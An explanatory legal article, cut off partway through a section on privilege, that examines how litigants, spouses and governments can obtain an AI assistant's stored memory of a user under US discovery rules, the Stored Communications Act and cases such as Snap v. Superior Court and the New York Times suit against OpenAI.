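# Who can read an AI assistant's memory of a person: lawsuits, divorce, death and government requests

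## What does an assistant keep about a person, and what law governs its disclosure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion apps such as Replika, keep information about their users from one conversation to the next. *Assistant memory* means all of this information, from chat transcripts to the software's inferences about the user. Most of it is stored on servers belonging to the *provider*, the company that runs the assistant, so an opponent in a lawsuit, a spouse, an heir or a police officer can try to obtain it. In the United States, the main statute on what a provider may disclose is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Courts have not yet settled whether it covers chatbots.

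Suppose a schoolteacher named Ruth has confided in one assistant for five years. She began with lesson plans, then asked about a dispute with her landlord and later about her marriage. During one bad winter, she described her panic attacks to it most nights. What record of these conversations now exists?

Most of the record is *transcripts* of everything Ruth and the assistant wrote. It also includes a list of short saved facts, such as her children's names or the dose of her medication, and the files she uploaded, among them her lease and some bank statements. The system writes a *memory summary*, a description of Ruth that it draws from past conversations and uses in later ones. Both the saved facts and the summary can include inferences that Ruth never typed, such as that she is thinking of leaving her husband or that she drinks when she cannot sleep. Copies of all this may be on her phone,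 in an archive she once exported to a shared laptop, and in the provider's backups, where deleted material can remain for a time.

Providers also keep some copies for their own purposes. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed the large providers' policies and found that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply allowed Anthropic to keep the related conversation for up to ten years. Google kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Ruth would not see either copy in her chat history.

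### From saved notes to automatic summaries

Assistants now create much of this material without any request from the user. ChatGPT's first memory feature, introduced in April 2024, was a list of notes. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its current system, the software wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Even so, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites an earlier study of ChatGPT in which users had initiated only 4% of the entries, while 28% contained personal information.

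In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from past chats. In June 2026 it began replacing the older system with one built on dreaming alone, starting with paying users in the United States. The new system combines many conversations into one account of the user and revises it over time. For example, if an entry says the user is going to Singapore in July, the system changes it in August to say the user went. A memory summary page shows the highlights, which the user can correct or dismiss.

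The change matters for anyone who wants to use the record as evidence. The 2024 list consisted of separate notes, each of which stayed as written until it was out of date. Software keeps rewriting the 2026 summary, though not the transcripts. A lawyer who obtains Ruth's summary in December learns how the system described her then, but the description that shaped its advice to her in March may no longer exist.

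Other products keep less, or show less of what they keep. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues invented two people with 83 personal attributes covering areas such as health, money and family, and worked these into ordinary conversations with five products without asking any of them to remember. They then deleted the chats, so that only the separate memory store should remain, and checked it by reading the memory page, asking a general question about what the assistant remembered, and asking about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up in any of these checks.

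| Product | Attributes stored | Shown on the memory page | Recovered by specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 71% |
| Replika | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 40% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 25% |

On average, specific questions brought out about 21 percentage points more than the memory page showed. The study used only two personas and left paid versions for later work, so the ranking could easily shift. The researchers also had to infer from the outside what was stored, so a fact that surfaced after they deleted the chats might have come from a leftover chat rather than a hidden profile. The source matters little for Ruth, because somebody could draw the fact out either way.

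Inferences matter more with companion apps. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants with similar memory systems. The companions more often stored the model's own interpretations of the user and the relationship, and they recorded a user's refusals as part of the relationship's history. The assistants used their memory mainly to track tasks. The researchers did not run the programs, and commercial apps with closed code may differ. But if Ruth's assistant had been a companion, her record would probably contain more statements about her that she did not make.

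### Three routes to the record

An outsider who wants Ruth's assistant memory can go through Ruth herself, through one of her devices, or through the provider.

In a lawsuit, the other side usually gets these records by asking Ruth for them. *Discovery* is the stage of a case when each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. Under Rule 34 of the federal civil rules, this includes electronic records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A party can control records that are on someone else's server. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court held that a city controlled text messages stored with its pager company because the city had the right to ask for them. By the same reasoning, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), a person who can log in and export a chatbot history has control of it. Ruth may still be able to object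 that a passage is covered by a *privilege*, a rule that lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. The best-known privilege protects what clients tell their lawyers.

A more direct way to read the assistant's memory is through Ruth's phone. Police generally need a *warrant* to search it, which is a judge's authorisation based on probable cause and limited to described places and things. If her husband knows the passcode, he can open the app without any legal document. He may still break the law, because section 2701 of the Stored Communications Act, as the Congressional Research Service (2022) outlines it, prohibits intentional access to stored communications without authorisation. Once in the account, he can read the memory page and also question the assistant. The audit by Jarin and colleagues suggests that a pointed question will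 often reveal information missing from that page.

The provider is the third place to seek the records, and Ruth has the least say there. A litigant or an investigator can serve it with a *subpoena*, a legal demand for records or testimony that usually doesn't require a judge to find probable cause first. The police can also serve it with a warrant. The 1986 Act largely determines whether the provider may comply and whether it must.

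### How the Stored Communications Act works

The Act is part of a larger 1986 law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which also covers wiretaps. Congress wrote it because the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, might not protect messages people stored with a company. The Act first classifies the company, then restricts what that company may disclose, and then sets out what the government can compel it to disclose.

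The classification has two categories. An *electronic communication service* gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". Email is the standard example. A *remote computing service* offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, which in 1986 meant firms that rented out time on large computers and today includes cloud storage. One company can be both. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for messages the recipient had not yet opened and as computing services for those already opened. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the two definitions also help determine the scope of later laws, including the foreign-intelligence surveillance programme known as Section 702, so a ruling about chatbots would affect much more than this Act.

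Section 2702 prohibits both kinds of provider from knowingly disclosing the *contents* of a communication, meaning what somebody said. A communication service must protect contents while they are in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup. A computing service must protect contents that it holds on a customer's behalf, including material created by computer processing of what the customer sent.

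The ban has exceptions. A provider may disclose contents to the person they were meant for, to the police in an emergency that threatens life, and to the government when it has used the procedures in section 2703. It may also disclose with the consent of the sender, an addressee or, in the case of a computing service, the subscriber. None of the exceptions mentions civil lawsuits, and courts have therefore refused to enforce civil subpoenas for contents, so Ruth's landlord could not ordinarily get her messages from a covered provider. He could ask a court to make Ruth consent, as a federal court in Kansas did to an email user in *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012).

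*Non-content data*, such as account details, login times and network addresses, is much less protected. A provider may give it to anyone except the government without breaking section 2702. The landlord could therefore use a subpoena to learn which nights Ruth used her account, but not what she wrote.

Section 2703 sets what the government can compel, in steps that depend on the type of data and on its age.

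| What the government wants | What the text of section 2703 requires |
|---|---|
| Contents in a communication service's electronic storage for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older contents, and contents held by a computing service | A warrant, or else a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
| Basic subscriber details, such as name, payment method and session times | A subpoena |

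The 180-day line made some sense when storage was expensive and people collected their mail promptly. McCutcheon (2024) treats it as one of the outdated parts of the Act, and it gives odd results for an assistant with a long memory. Under the Act's literal text, a warrant requirement protects what Ruth wrote last week if her provider is a communication service, but nearly everything she wrote in the previous four and a half years lacks that protection. The age of her memory summary is even harder to determine, because the system may have rewritten it yesterday from chats from the first winter.

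In practice, the providers have narrowed this gap. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored email, and large technology companies have since tended to insist on one for all contents. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that OpenAI's policy demands a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, the maker of Grok, has a looser policy that refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Companies can change these policies, and how far *Warshak* applies to chatbots depends partly on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily share with others.

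### Whether a chatbot fits

All of this assumes that Ruth's provider falls into one of the two categories. As of mid-2026, Colorado Lawyer had identified no reported decision directly addressing whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication.

Most specialists think it is. Pfefferkorn bases the argument on how courts treat websites. For more than twenty years, they have accepted that what passes between a browser and a server is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and they have treated search queries and text entered in online forms as contents. By this reasoning, both Ruth's prompts and the assistant's replies are contents. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers agreed that many chatbots probably belong in both categories. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update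 a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI among the companies that the 1986 law governs.

The government acted as if it agreed in 2025, when a Homeland Security Investigations agent seeking a ChatGPT user's records applied for a warrant and cited section 2703. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession but admits that the agent may have copied the paragraph from a template for email warrants. Colorado Lawyer takes *Frank v. Gaos*, a lawsuit over Google's handling of search queries, as recognition that queries are protected contents. Both are weak evidence. The parties in *Frank* settled, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 on a question of standing without interpreting the Act.

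The first category is hard to apply to Ruth's assistant because an email company carries messages between other people, while Ruth writes to the assistant itself. The website cases show that words typed into a site are a communication, but not that the site's owner provides a communication *service*. In 2005, in litigation over JetBlue's passenger data, a federal court in New York held that an airline does not become a provider of such a service by taking bookings online. An addressee can also consent to disclosure, so if the provider counts as the addressee of everything Ruth wrote, it could itself consent, and the ban would protect her very little.

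The second category looks like a better match. Ruth uses the assistant for storage and processing, and a memory summary is material that a computer created by processing what she sent. European lawyers have faced a similar question under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, where a service must store information at the user's request to count as a "hosting service." *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies with respect to prompts, because it cannot hold a coherent conversation without keeping earlier input, so a user who writes a prompt is implicitly asking for storage. The Act governs platforms' duties toward unlawful content and does not control who may read Ruth's chats, but the reasoning would help an American court that wanted to find storage on the customer's behalf.

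But the American ban on disclosure by computing services covers only contents that the provider holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer, and it does not apply if the provider has authority to access them in order to provide other services. Writing a memory summary for Ruth's own use looks like processing for Ruth. Training the next model on her conversations is much harder to describe that way. Mireshghallah and Li found in late 2025 that all the major providers trained on consumer chats unless the user opted out.

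According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, California prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel, and the defence subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, hoping to show that he was violent. The companies argued that the Stored Communications Act barred disclosure. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2024, holding that the companies' ability to access and use customers' information for their own business "takes them outside the strictures of the Act". If that reasoning is right, it seems to apply at least as strongly to an AI provider that trains on chats as to a social network that mines messages for its own business.

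Snap argues in its *Petition for Review* that stored content remains protected even if the company also uses it for something else, and that federal appeals courts have read the Act this way. EFF, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument to the California Supreme Court, saying that Congress meant to protect users of services whose operators can see what they store. This seems the stronger reading of Congress's intent, because email providers have long scanned mail for spam and advertising, and on the Court of Appeal's view a great deal of ordinary email might lose its protection too. But the "solely" condition is in the Act's text, and Snap's reading must give it some effect.

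Under the Court of Appeal's approach, Ruth's protection could oddly depend on a training switch in her settings, which she may never have opened. If training is on, the Act might not cover her provider at all. A civil litigant could then use a subpoena to get her transcripts from the provider, and the provider could volunteer them to an investigator without breaking section 2702. Ruth would have to rely on the Constitution, state privacy law and the provider's own promises.

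Higher courts have been slow to settle the matter even for social media. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the Snap decision, and the parties finished their briefs in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a law firm's page on the case. The court had not ruled by the summer of 2026. The Oregon Supreme Court took up a related question in *Oregon v. Ayon Urbano* (2026), in which a criminal defendant wanted records from Meta and argued that, if the Act prevented him from getting them, it violated his constitutional right to obtain evidence. The court had taken the case to decide that issue, but in June 2026 it declined to do so on the record before it.

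Congress could end the uncertainty more quickly than the courts. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) presents a draft amendment that would require a warrant whenever the government compels a provider to disclose contents, regardless of their age or whether the user has opened them. The amendment would also redefine "processing services" to suit current technology. Much of Ruth's protection may depend on that phrase.

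## Can an opponent in a lawsuit obtain a person's assistant memory?

An opponent can usually obtain the parts of a person's assistant memory that are relevant to the case, most simply by demanding them from that person. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies disclose, but it does not stop a court from ordering a user to hand over their own chats. The uncertainty about whether the Act covers chatbots therefore matters mainly when the opponent goes to the provider instead.

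Nobody has a good count of how often opponents in lawsuits obtain a person's chatbot logs. A Washington Post review found such logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). Lawyers have probably read such logs in many more, because they don't have to present in court everything they obtain.

### What the user has to hand over

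Rule 26 of the federal civil rules sets the scope of discovery, and most states have a similar rule. A party may obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". The court judges proportionality by considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

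Suppose Ruth's landlord sues her for $4,000 in unpaid rent, and she answers that she withheld it because he ignored a leak. His lawyer asks for all her conversations with any AI assistant. Ruth can object to most of this request because her lesson plans have nothing to do with the rent, and a lawyer's review of five years of chats could easily cost more than $4,000. But she would have to produce the conversations in which she asked whether she could stop paying, drafted letters to the landlord, or described the leak, even if she called it minor.

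A claim for emotional harm can expose much more of an assistant's memory than a claim about rent. Suppose Ruth countersues, claiming that the damp and the landlord's threats caused her panic attacks. The conversations from her bad winter become relevant because they record when the attacks began and what she thought was causing them. The landlord's lawyer will also want the chats about her marriage, to argue that the marriage caused the attacks. Ruth can ask the judge to limit the request to certain months and subjects, and many judges would agree.

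Chat records are also harder to sort than email. Ruth's lawyer can search her mailbox for messages to and from the landlord, but can't filter her assistant transcripts that way because every message is to or from the assistant. A single conversation may cover the leak, her husband and a prescription. Somebody has to read all of it and redact the irrelevant parts, and the two sides may then argue about what was redacted.

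The landlord can also request the memory summary, because Rule 34 covers "data compilations" as well as documents. Under Rule 26, information does not have to be admissible at trial to be discoverable. The landlord could therefore obtain a line saying that Ruth drinks when she can't sleep, and his lawyer could ask her about it under oath, even if a judge later kept it from the jury because the software had only guessed it.

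It's less clear whether the landlord could make Ruth question the assistant for him. He would have good reason to try, because the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that specific questions brought out facts missing from the memory page. Rule 34 generally covers records that already exist, and an assistant's answer is new text. But the rule also allows the other side to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, and a lawyer could argue that asking the assistant fifty specific questions is a test. Courts should be reluctant to accept that argument, because an answer may mix stored facts with guesses and the questioning could extend to any part of Ruth's life. A demand for the stored entries themselves, limited by subject, would give the landlord better evidence and expose less about Ruth.

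### A teenager's chats in the public record

In 2023 a boy identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, saying that their apps had caused him years of addiction and mental health problems. In October 2024, while the case was going on, the 14-year-old told ChatGPT that his father expected a million-dollar settlement and had asked what would make him happy if that didn't. The boy asked ChatGPT what his father meant. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that the companies' lawyers later put this question into the public record, along with other intimate conversations he had with ChatGPT.

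The defence had good reason to want the chats. R.K.C. had made his mental health the subject of the case, and what he wrote about his family and moods might point to causes other than the apps. His question about the settlement is weaker evidence. A lawyer could use it to suggest that the family was thinking about money, but it has very little bearing on whether an app harmed him.

The case ended before a jury could consider the logs. By late July 2026, R.K.C.'s lawyers had settled with three of the companies, which denied his allegations, and had dropped the claim against Meta, partly because they doubted that he could get through a trial lasting weeks. Mike Morgan, a partner at one of his law firms, said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended. If he is right, R.K.C. lost his privacy through a disclosure that didn't affect the outcome. Morgan also said that a fifteen-year-old may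 tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising that a defence expert could quote them.

The usual safeguard is a *protective order*, which a judge can issue under Rule 26(c), for good cause, to shield a person from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". Under a typical order, a party marks sensitive documents as confidential, only the lawyers and their experts may read them, and everyone returns or destroys the copies afterwards. This works well while the two sides are exchanging documents, but less well once a lawyer attaches a chat to a motion, because the public has a general right to see court records and the judge needs a separate reason to seal one. Initials hid R.K.C.'s name, but anyone could still read what he had written.

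English courts are more protective by default. A party who receives a document through disclosure, the English equivalent of discovery, may use it only for that case unless the court or the document's owner agrees otherwise, or until someone reads it or refers to it at a public hearing. Federal courts do not impose this limit by default, so if Ruth does not get a protective order, the landlord can generally show her chats to anyone he likes.

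### Deleting the record

A tyre salesman in Michigan got into trouble over deleted emails because of what he had asked ChatGPT about them. His former employer sued him in 2025, claiming he had solicited its customers after leaving for a rival. He said he had never electronically signed the non-compete agreement. After several months of discovery, his lawyer offered a complete search of his devices to show he had nothing to hide.

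The search turned up a ChatGPT conversation from after the lawsuit began. According to court records quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck, the salesman said he had deleted an email from his Yahoo account a year earlier. He asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve it, and then whether it would remain irretrievable by Yahoo even if a court issued a subpoena. His former employer accused him of tampering with evidence and said the chat undermined his story about the agreement. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information. She ordered him to pay the employer's lawyers for the extra work he had caused, in an amount not yet set, and let the case continue with further discovery.

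The salesman's lawyer had probably given away more than the rules required. The committee that drafts the federal rules has said that Rule 34 creates no routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems, and judges often refuse demands to search whole devices. The chat also doesn't show why the salesman deleted the email. His mention of a subpoena shows what worried him at the time of the chat, but if he had deleted the email a year earlier, he may have done so before anyone expected a lawsuit, when he was free to delete it.

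The duty to preserve evidence begins when a person should reasonably expect litigation. In federal court, Rule 37(e) covers the loss of electronic records. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quotes it, the rule applies only if a party "failed to take reasonable steps to preserve" the information and nobody can restore or replace it through further discovery. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The harshest penalties require proof that the party intended to keep the evidence from the other side, and even serious carelessness isn't enough. With that proof, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, or may end the case in the opponent's favour.

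So Ruth did nothing wrong if she cleared her chat history two years before the leak, but the judge will want to know why if she clears it the night the landlord's letter arrives. She might escape sanctions under Rule 37(e) if the missing conversations turn up in the archive she exported to the family laptop, because the landlord would then have a replacement. Intent can also be difficult to prove. In the Delaware case, a forensic expert reported that no analysis could establish how many messages someone had deleted or when. The Michigan employer had unusually helpful evidence because its opponent had described his deletion to a chatbot.

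Lawyers who delete their own chats also risk suspension. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), an employment case in Alabama, the plaintiff's lawyer deleted his ChatGPT logs to hide his use of false legal citations that the software had produced. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that the federal court's sanctions included a suspension. Exterro, which sells software for managing electronic evidence, notes that courts are often lenient about mistakes with technology when lawyers are candid about them.

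Temporary chats and automatic rewriting of memory raise harder problems than deliberate deletion. Nobody has to create a record for a future opponent, but a person who already expects a lawsuit may not be allowed to let relevant messages disappear. During litigation over its Play Store, Google let employees decide whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after a day. In 2023 a federal judge held that the company had failed to preserve evidence. By the same reasoning, Ruth would take a risk if she used temporary chats to discuss the leak after receiving the landlord's letter.

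If Ruth keeps using the assistant, the software may automatically replace an entry about the leak in its memory summary before anyone copies it. To show that it took reasonable steps to preserve the summary, a large company with a legal department would probably have to export it or switch off the updates. Courts may expect less of Ruth. Under the drafting committee's notes, judges should consider a party's experience with litigation, and few private people would know that the summary changes. The loss would also be less serious because the transcripts from which the system wrote the summary would normally survive. A prudent lawyer would still ask Ruth to save a dated copy on the day she hires them.

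### Asking the provider instead

The landlord may prefer to seek the memory from the company, particularly if he thinks Ruth is hiding something. For email, the leading case against this is *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Jason O'Grady ran a website that published details of an unreleased Apple product. To find out who had leaked them, Apple sought a subpoena to the company that stored the site's email. Apple argued that Congress could not have meant to exempt stored messages from civil discovery. A California appeals court disagreed, because the Stored Communications Act makes no exception for civil subpoenas. The court added that a litigant could still seek messages from the people who had sent or received them.

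That last point is less reassuring when the messages are chats. An email normally involves at least two people, so if one deletes it, another may still have a copy. Ruth is the only person in her conversations with the assistant. If she has deleted her copies, the provider may have the only remaining ones, and the rule in *O'Grady* would prevent the landlord from getting them from the provider unless she consents or a judge orders her to consent.

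OpenAI (2026) published a separate policy for these requests in April. The company accepts subpoenas and orders from two courts, the Santa Clara Superior Court and the federal court for Northern California. A litigant elsewhere must first have a California court adopt the demand. The request should name the product, identify the account, for instance by email address, and state the categories of information and the period it covers. OpenAI warns that a name, phone number or network address alone may not be enough to find an account. It promises to notify users before disclosing their data where legally possible. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the litigant must serve OpenAI's Irish company under Irish law and the rules for cross-border cases.

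Ruth's strongest protection in the policy is that OpenAI may object to a litigant's request for data about the opposing party until the litigant has exhausted discovery from that party. The landlord may therefore have to ask Ruth first. This is sensible, since she knows which chats concern the leak and can raise her own objections, while the company would have to guess which chats are relevant. But OpenAI doesn't promise to withhold chat contents from every civil subpoena. It says it will produce information only as applicable law permits, and the California Supreme Court is considering what that law permits in *Snap v. Superior Court*.

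English law is more open to requests of this kind and has no close equivalent of the rule in *O'Grady*. A court may order a company that is not a party to the case to produce documents if they are likely to support the applicant's case or damage another party's, and if disclosure is necessary to resolve the claim fairly or to save costs. In practice, an English landlord would have difficulty enforcing the order against a company abroad.

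### Where the Snap case stands

The dispute over Samuel Pina's social media is the third in a series of California cases in which criminal defendants sought other people's messages. In 2018, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, the state Supreme Court held that a user who makes a post public consents to its disclosure, so the Act does not protect it. Posts with a restricted audience remained protected. If Ruth published a chat through a public link, she would probably be consenting to the disclosure of that chat, but not of the rest of her history.

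Two years later, in another case named *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a man accused of trying to murder Jeffrey Renteria asked for all of Renteria's Facebook communications, including private messages. Cantil-Sakauye (2020), the state's chief justice, wrote the opinion, which sent the case back for a proper review of whether the defendant had good cause for the subpoena. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the companies' business model took them outside the Act. Cantil-Sakauye examined that theory in a long concurrence, which the California Court of Appeal drew on when it ruled against Snap and Meta in 2024.

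The Court of Appeal would have had the companies give the messages first to the trial judge, who would decide in private which were relevant, rather than directly to Adrian Pina, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court will address discoverability of Facebook posts in criminal cases* (2024). MLex's *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital* (2025) reports that Pina's lawyers have since told the Supreme Court that the companies cannot shield evidence merely because it is digital. They have a point about fairness, because Samuel is dead and cannot produce his own messages, and Pina is facing a murder charge. A landlord seeking $4,000 from a living tenant needs the provider's help much less. But the Court of Appeal's reading of the statute depends on what the company does with the messages, so it would apply equally to the landlord.

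The California Supreme Court (2026) still listed the case as pending on 31 July. In April, At the Lectern's *An updated list of old cases* (2026) counted it among the ten oldest unargued cases on the court's docket, excluding death penalty cases, and noted that the court had not yet sent the letter that precedes oral argument. At the Lectern is a blog by Horvitz & Levy, a law firm that filed a brief in the case. While the case is pending, the Court of Appeal's opinion is not binding, but lawyers may cite it as potentially persuasive.

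If the California Supreme Court adopts the business-model theory, the ruling would affect AI providers that train on chats in cases from well beyond California. OpenAI's policy sends litigants from other states to California for their subpoenas, where state judges would have to follow the ruling. Federal judges would not, because the Act is a federal statute, so the result might depend on whether a state or federal court issued the subpoena. Even if the theory applied, the landlord would have to show that the chats were relevant and answer OpenAI's objection that he should have asked Ruth first.

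A victory for Snap would settle less for chatbots. It would establish that a company can use customers' messages for its own purposes and remain under the Act, but a court would still have to decide whether an assistant is one of the services the Act covers. The Supreme Court could also again avoid interpreting the Act, because the second question before it is whether Pina had good cause for his subpoena. If he did not, he would lose regardless of what the Act means.

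### People who are not in the lawsuit

A lawsuit can affect Ruth's chats even if she isn't involved in it. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, saying that it trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT can reproduce them. To prove this, they wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to its users.

The plaintiffs first tried to preserve evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to keep, in a separate store, every record of ChatGPT's output that it would normally have erased. According to VentureBeat (2025), this included chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that were supposed to disappear when the session closed. OpenAI complied at once but did not tell users until 5 June, so for three weeks people could delete chats without knowing that the company was keeping copies.

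The publishers argued that deleted chats might contain copies of their articles. They also suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation. If so, the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. At a hearing on 27 May, two weeks after the order to keep everything, Judge Wang asked the parties for a sampling plan to test whether deleted chats differed materially from the ones users had kept.

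OpenAI replied that the publishers were speculating, and that it would have to store billions of extra records to satisfy them. In OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said the order conflicted with the company's promise to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI kept the material in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and business customers who built on OpenAI's software without a special agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Ordinary users had no such contract, so OpenAI held records of their chats that a court could order it to preserve.

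Users had little say in court either. One user, Aidan Hunt, asked to join the case and described the order as a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang refused his request, pointing out that a private company was holding the data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit. She was right about that, which makes the comparison with surveillance a poor one. But her refusal left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy while it was also trying to limit the evidence against itself, and the publishers could fairly question which it cared about more.

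OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. But Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs already saved stayed available for the case and that OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the Times had flagged. OpenAI said in an October update that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, but no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. If Ruth deleted a chat about her panic attacks in June 2025, a copy may have remained for months after the order ended, though a British teacher's deleted chat was more likely to be gone.

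### Twenty million conversations

In July 2025 the publishers also asked for 120 million chats that users had not deleted. OpenAI offered 20 million, taken at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and removed identifying details from them. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI then proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

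OpenAI had a serious argument that handing over the logs would violate users' privacy. Each log held a whole conversation, and OpenAI told the court that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. To find the few chats that mattered, a newspaper's lawyers could read unrelated users' questions about illness, debt or divorce, and hardly any of those users would ever learn of it.

The publishers replied that they also needed the chats that looked irrelevant. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission and depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. An expert judging how often ChatGPT replaces a newspaper article needs to know how else people use it, because a file containing only the matches would show that copying occurred, but not whether it happened in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. The publishers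 also had no reason to trust a search that OpenAI had designed.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November. She found that the company had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk when a protective order was in force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). She refused to reconsider in December, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents". Stein saw no rule requiring a court to choose the least intrusive form of discovery, and he rejected a comparison with wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

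The size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order all protected users. The sample size is a weaker protection than it sounds, because one person can have many conversations in the pool. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at tens of billions of logs. If the sample came from a pool of 20 billion, each conversation had a one in a thousand chance of being selected. For someone with 500 conversations in the pool, the chance that at least one was selected would be about 39%.

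Removing names and addresses helps protect a person's identity, but a long conversation can identify its author without them. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of usernames. Because each person's searches were grouped together, New York Times reporters were soon able to trace one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia. A single chat contains fewer clues, unless it mentions a combination of identifying details, such as a small school, a sick child and a lawsuit over a leak.

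Users' privacy therefore depends mostly on the protective order. A lawyer could still recognise a neighbour in a chat, but the order forbids using what the chat says outside the case, and the publishers have no interest in Ruth's marriage. The judges' decision to require a whole sample was reasonable on the evidence they had. But they could have protected users better by having a neutral expert run both sides' searches on OpenAI's own computers and release only the counts and the matching chats. That would have addressed the publishers' worry about a biased search without giving them the rest of the sample.

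*O'Grady* raises another problem, because if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, it restricts disclosure of a conversation's contents even after the person's name is removed. The Act has no general exception for cases in which the provider is the defendant. The parties argued about the logs' relevance, the burden of producing them and privacy, so the January ruling is weak authority on whether the Act protects chats. It is much stronger authority that a judge may order an AI company to produce the conversations of people who have no part in the case.

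## Does lawyer-client protection cover conversations with an assistant?

Attorney-client privilege does not normally cover what a person tells an AI assistant about a legal problem, because the assistant is not a lawyer. *Work product*, a separate rule for material that people prepare for litigation, covers more of these conversations. In 2026 American courts mostly applied it to people who represent themselves. The courts disagree about whether it covers people who have a lawyer but consult a chatbot on their own.

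The privilege has three conditions: the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must intend to keep it confidential and actually do so, and its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice. An opponent cannot obtain a communication that meets all three, however useful it would be. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so Ruth's landlord can ask when she first noticed the leak, but not what she told her lawyer about it.

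Rule 26(b)(3) of the federal civil rules protects work product, which includes documents that a party or the party's representative prepared "in anticipation of litigation or for trial". Opponents can still get these documents by showing that they substantially need them and have no other reasonable way to get the equivalent, though courts guard a lawyer's own opinions much more closely. Telling almost any outsider about a privileged conversation gives up lawyer-client privilege, but work product normally stays protected unless it goes to an opponent or becomes much more likely to reach one.

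### The reports Bradley Heppner made with Claude

Bradley Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and knowing he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this. FBI agents arrested him that November, searched his home under a warrant and seized papers and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege, and the prosecutors set the documents aside until the judge ruled.

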